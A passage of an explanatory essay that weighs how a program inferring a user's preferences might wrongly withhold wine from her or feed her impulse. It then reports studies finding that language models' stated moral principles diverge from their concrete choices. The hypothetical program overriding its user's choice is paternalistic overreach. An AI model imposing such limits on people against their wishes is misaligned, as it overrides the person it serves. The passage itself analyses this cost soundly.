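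### The cost of each mistake

We can roughly compare the two mistakes using the two models of Nora's evenings. In Model A, she prefers drinking by 1, so a program that takes the wine away leaves her worse off by 1. In Model B, she prefers abstaining by 2 but drinks on impulse, so a program that keeps supplying wine leaves her worse off by 2. If these were the only harms, the program should remove the wine whenever it estimates the probability of Model B at more than one third.

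But Nora may mind being overruled. If that lowers her reward by 1 in both models, the program should remove the wine only if the chance of Model B is above two in three. If it lowers her reward by 2, the program should never remove the wine. All this assumes that a unit of reward means the same in both models, which we can't establish from her behaviour.

Asking Nora at breakfast is usually better than either policy. In Model A she says yes and gets her wine, and in Model B she says no. If the program waits until eight to ask, she says yes in both models. She might say no at breakfast just to seem committed, but she can correct that mistake herself with only a short walk to buy a bottle on her way home.

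Both mistakes can also be hard to detect. If the program feeds an impulse, Nora drinks more and the order history looks like a success, just as Omar's sessions kept getting longer until he quit. If it wrongly removes the wine, she may complain or switch to another program, but she may also do neither, and the program will record a month without wine as progress. To find out, it would have to offer the wine again from time to time and ask her at a calm moment whether she wants it.

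A company with millions of users will have people of both kinds, so any single rule will be wrong for some of them. Khambatta and colleagues found a benefit on average, but some people may still have been worse off. Optional limits like those in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment avoid part of the problem, since people who are content with their habits can leave the limits off. A program that infers preferences and limitations together could help decide whom to offer a limit. If the program misjudges someone, offering a limit does less harm than imposing one, though people who don't recognise their own weakness may turn the offer down.

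### Language models' own principles and choices

Language models can also state one principle and choose by another. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions and then gave them related concrete cases. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two. Across 23 such questions, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general question and the concrete cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84 per cent of the general questions. Some of the differences may not be inconsistencies, since a model can accept trading one life for five without accepting two for five. The measured gap also depends on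 which answers models are allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models. When they allowed "depends" or "equal" as answers to the general questions, the correlation between the ranking of values a model stated and the ranking implied by its choices rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 for one large Llama model. When they also allowed those answers in the concrete cases, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Gu and colleagues think a model departs from its stated principle because the context brings a different principle into play. They leave to future work how models represent competing principles and what makes one prevail. Neither study shows whether such a model has a different priority or fails to apply the one it stated, and it may have no settled preference.
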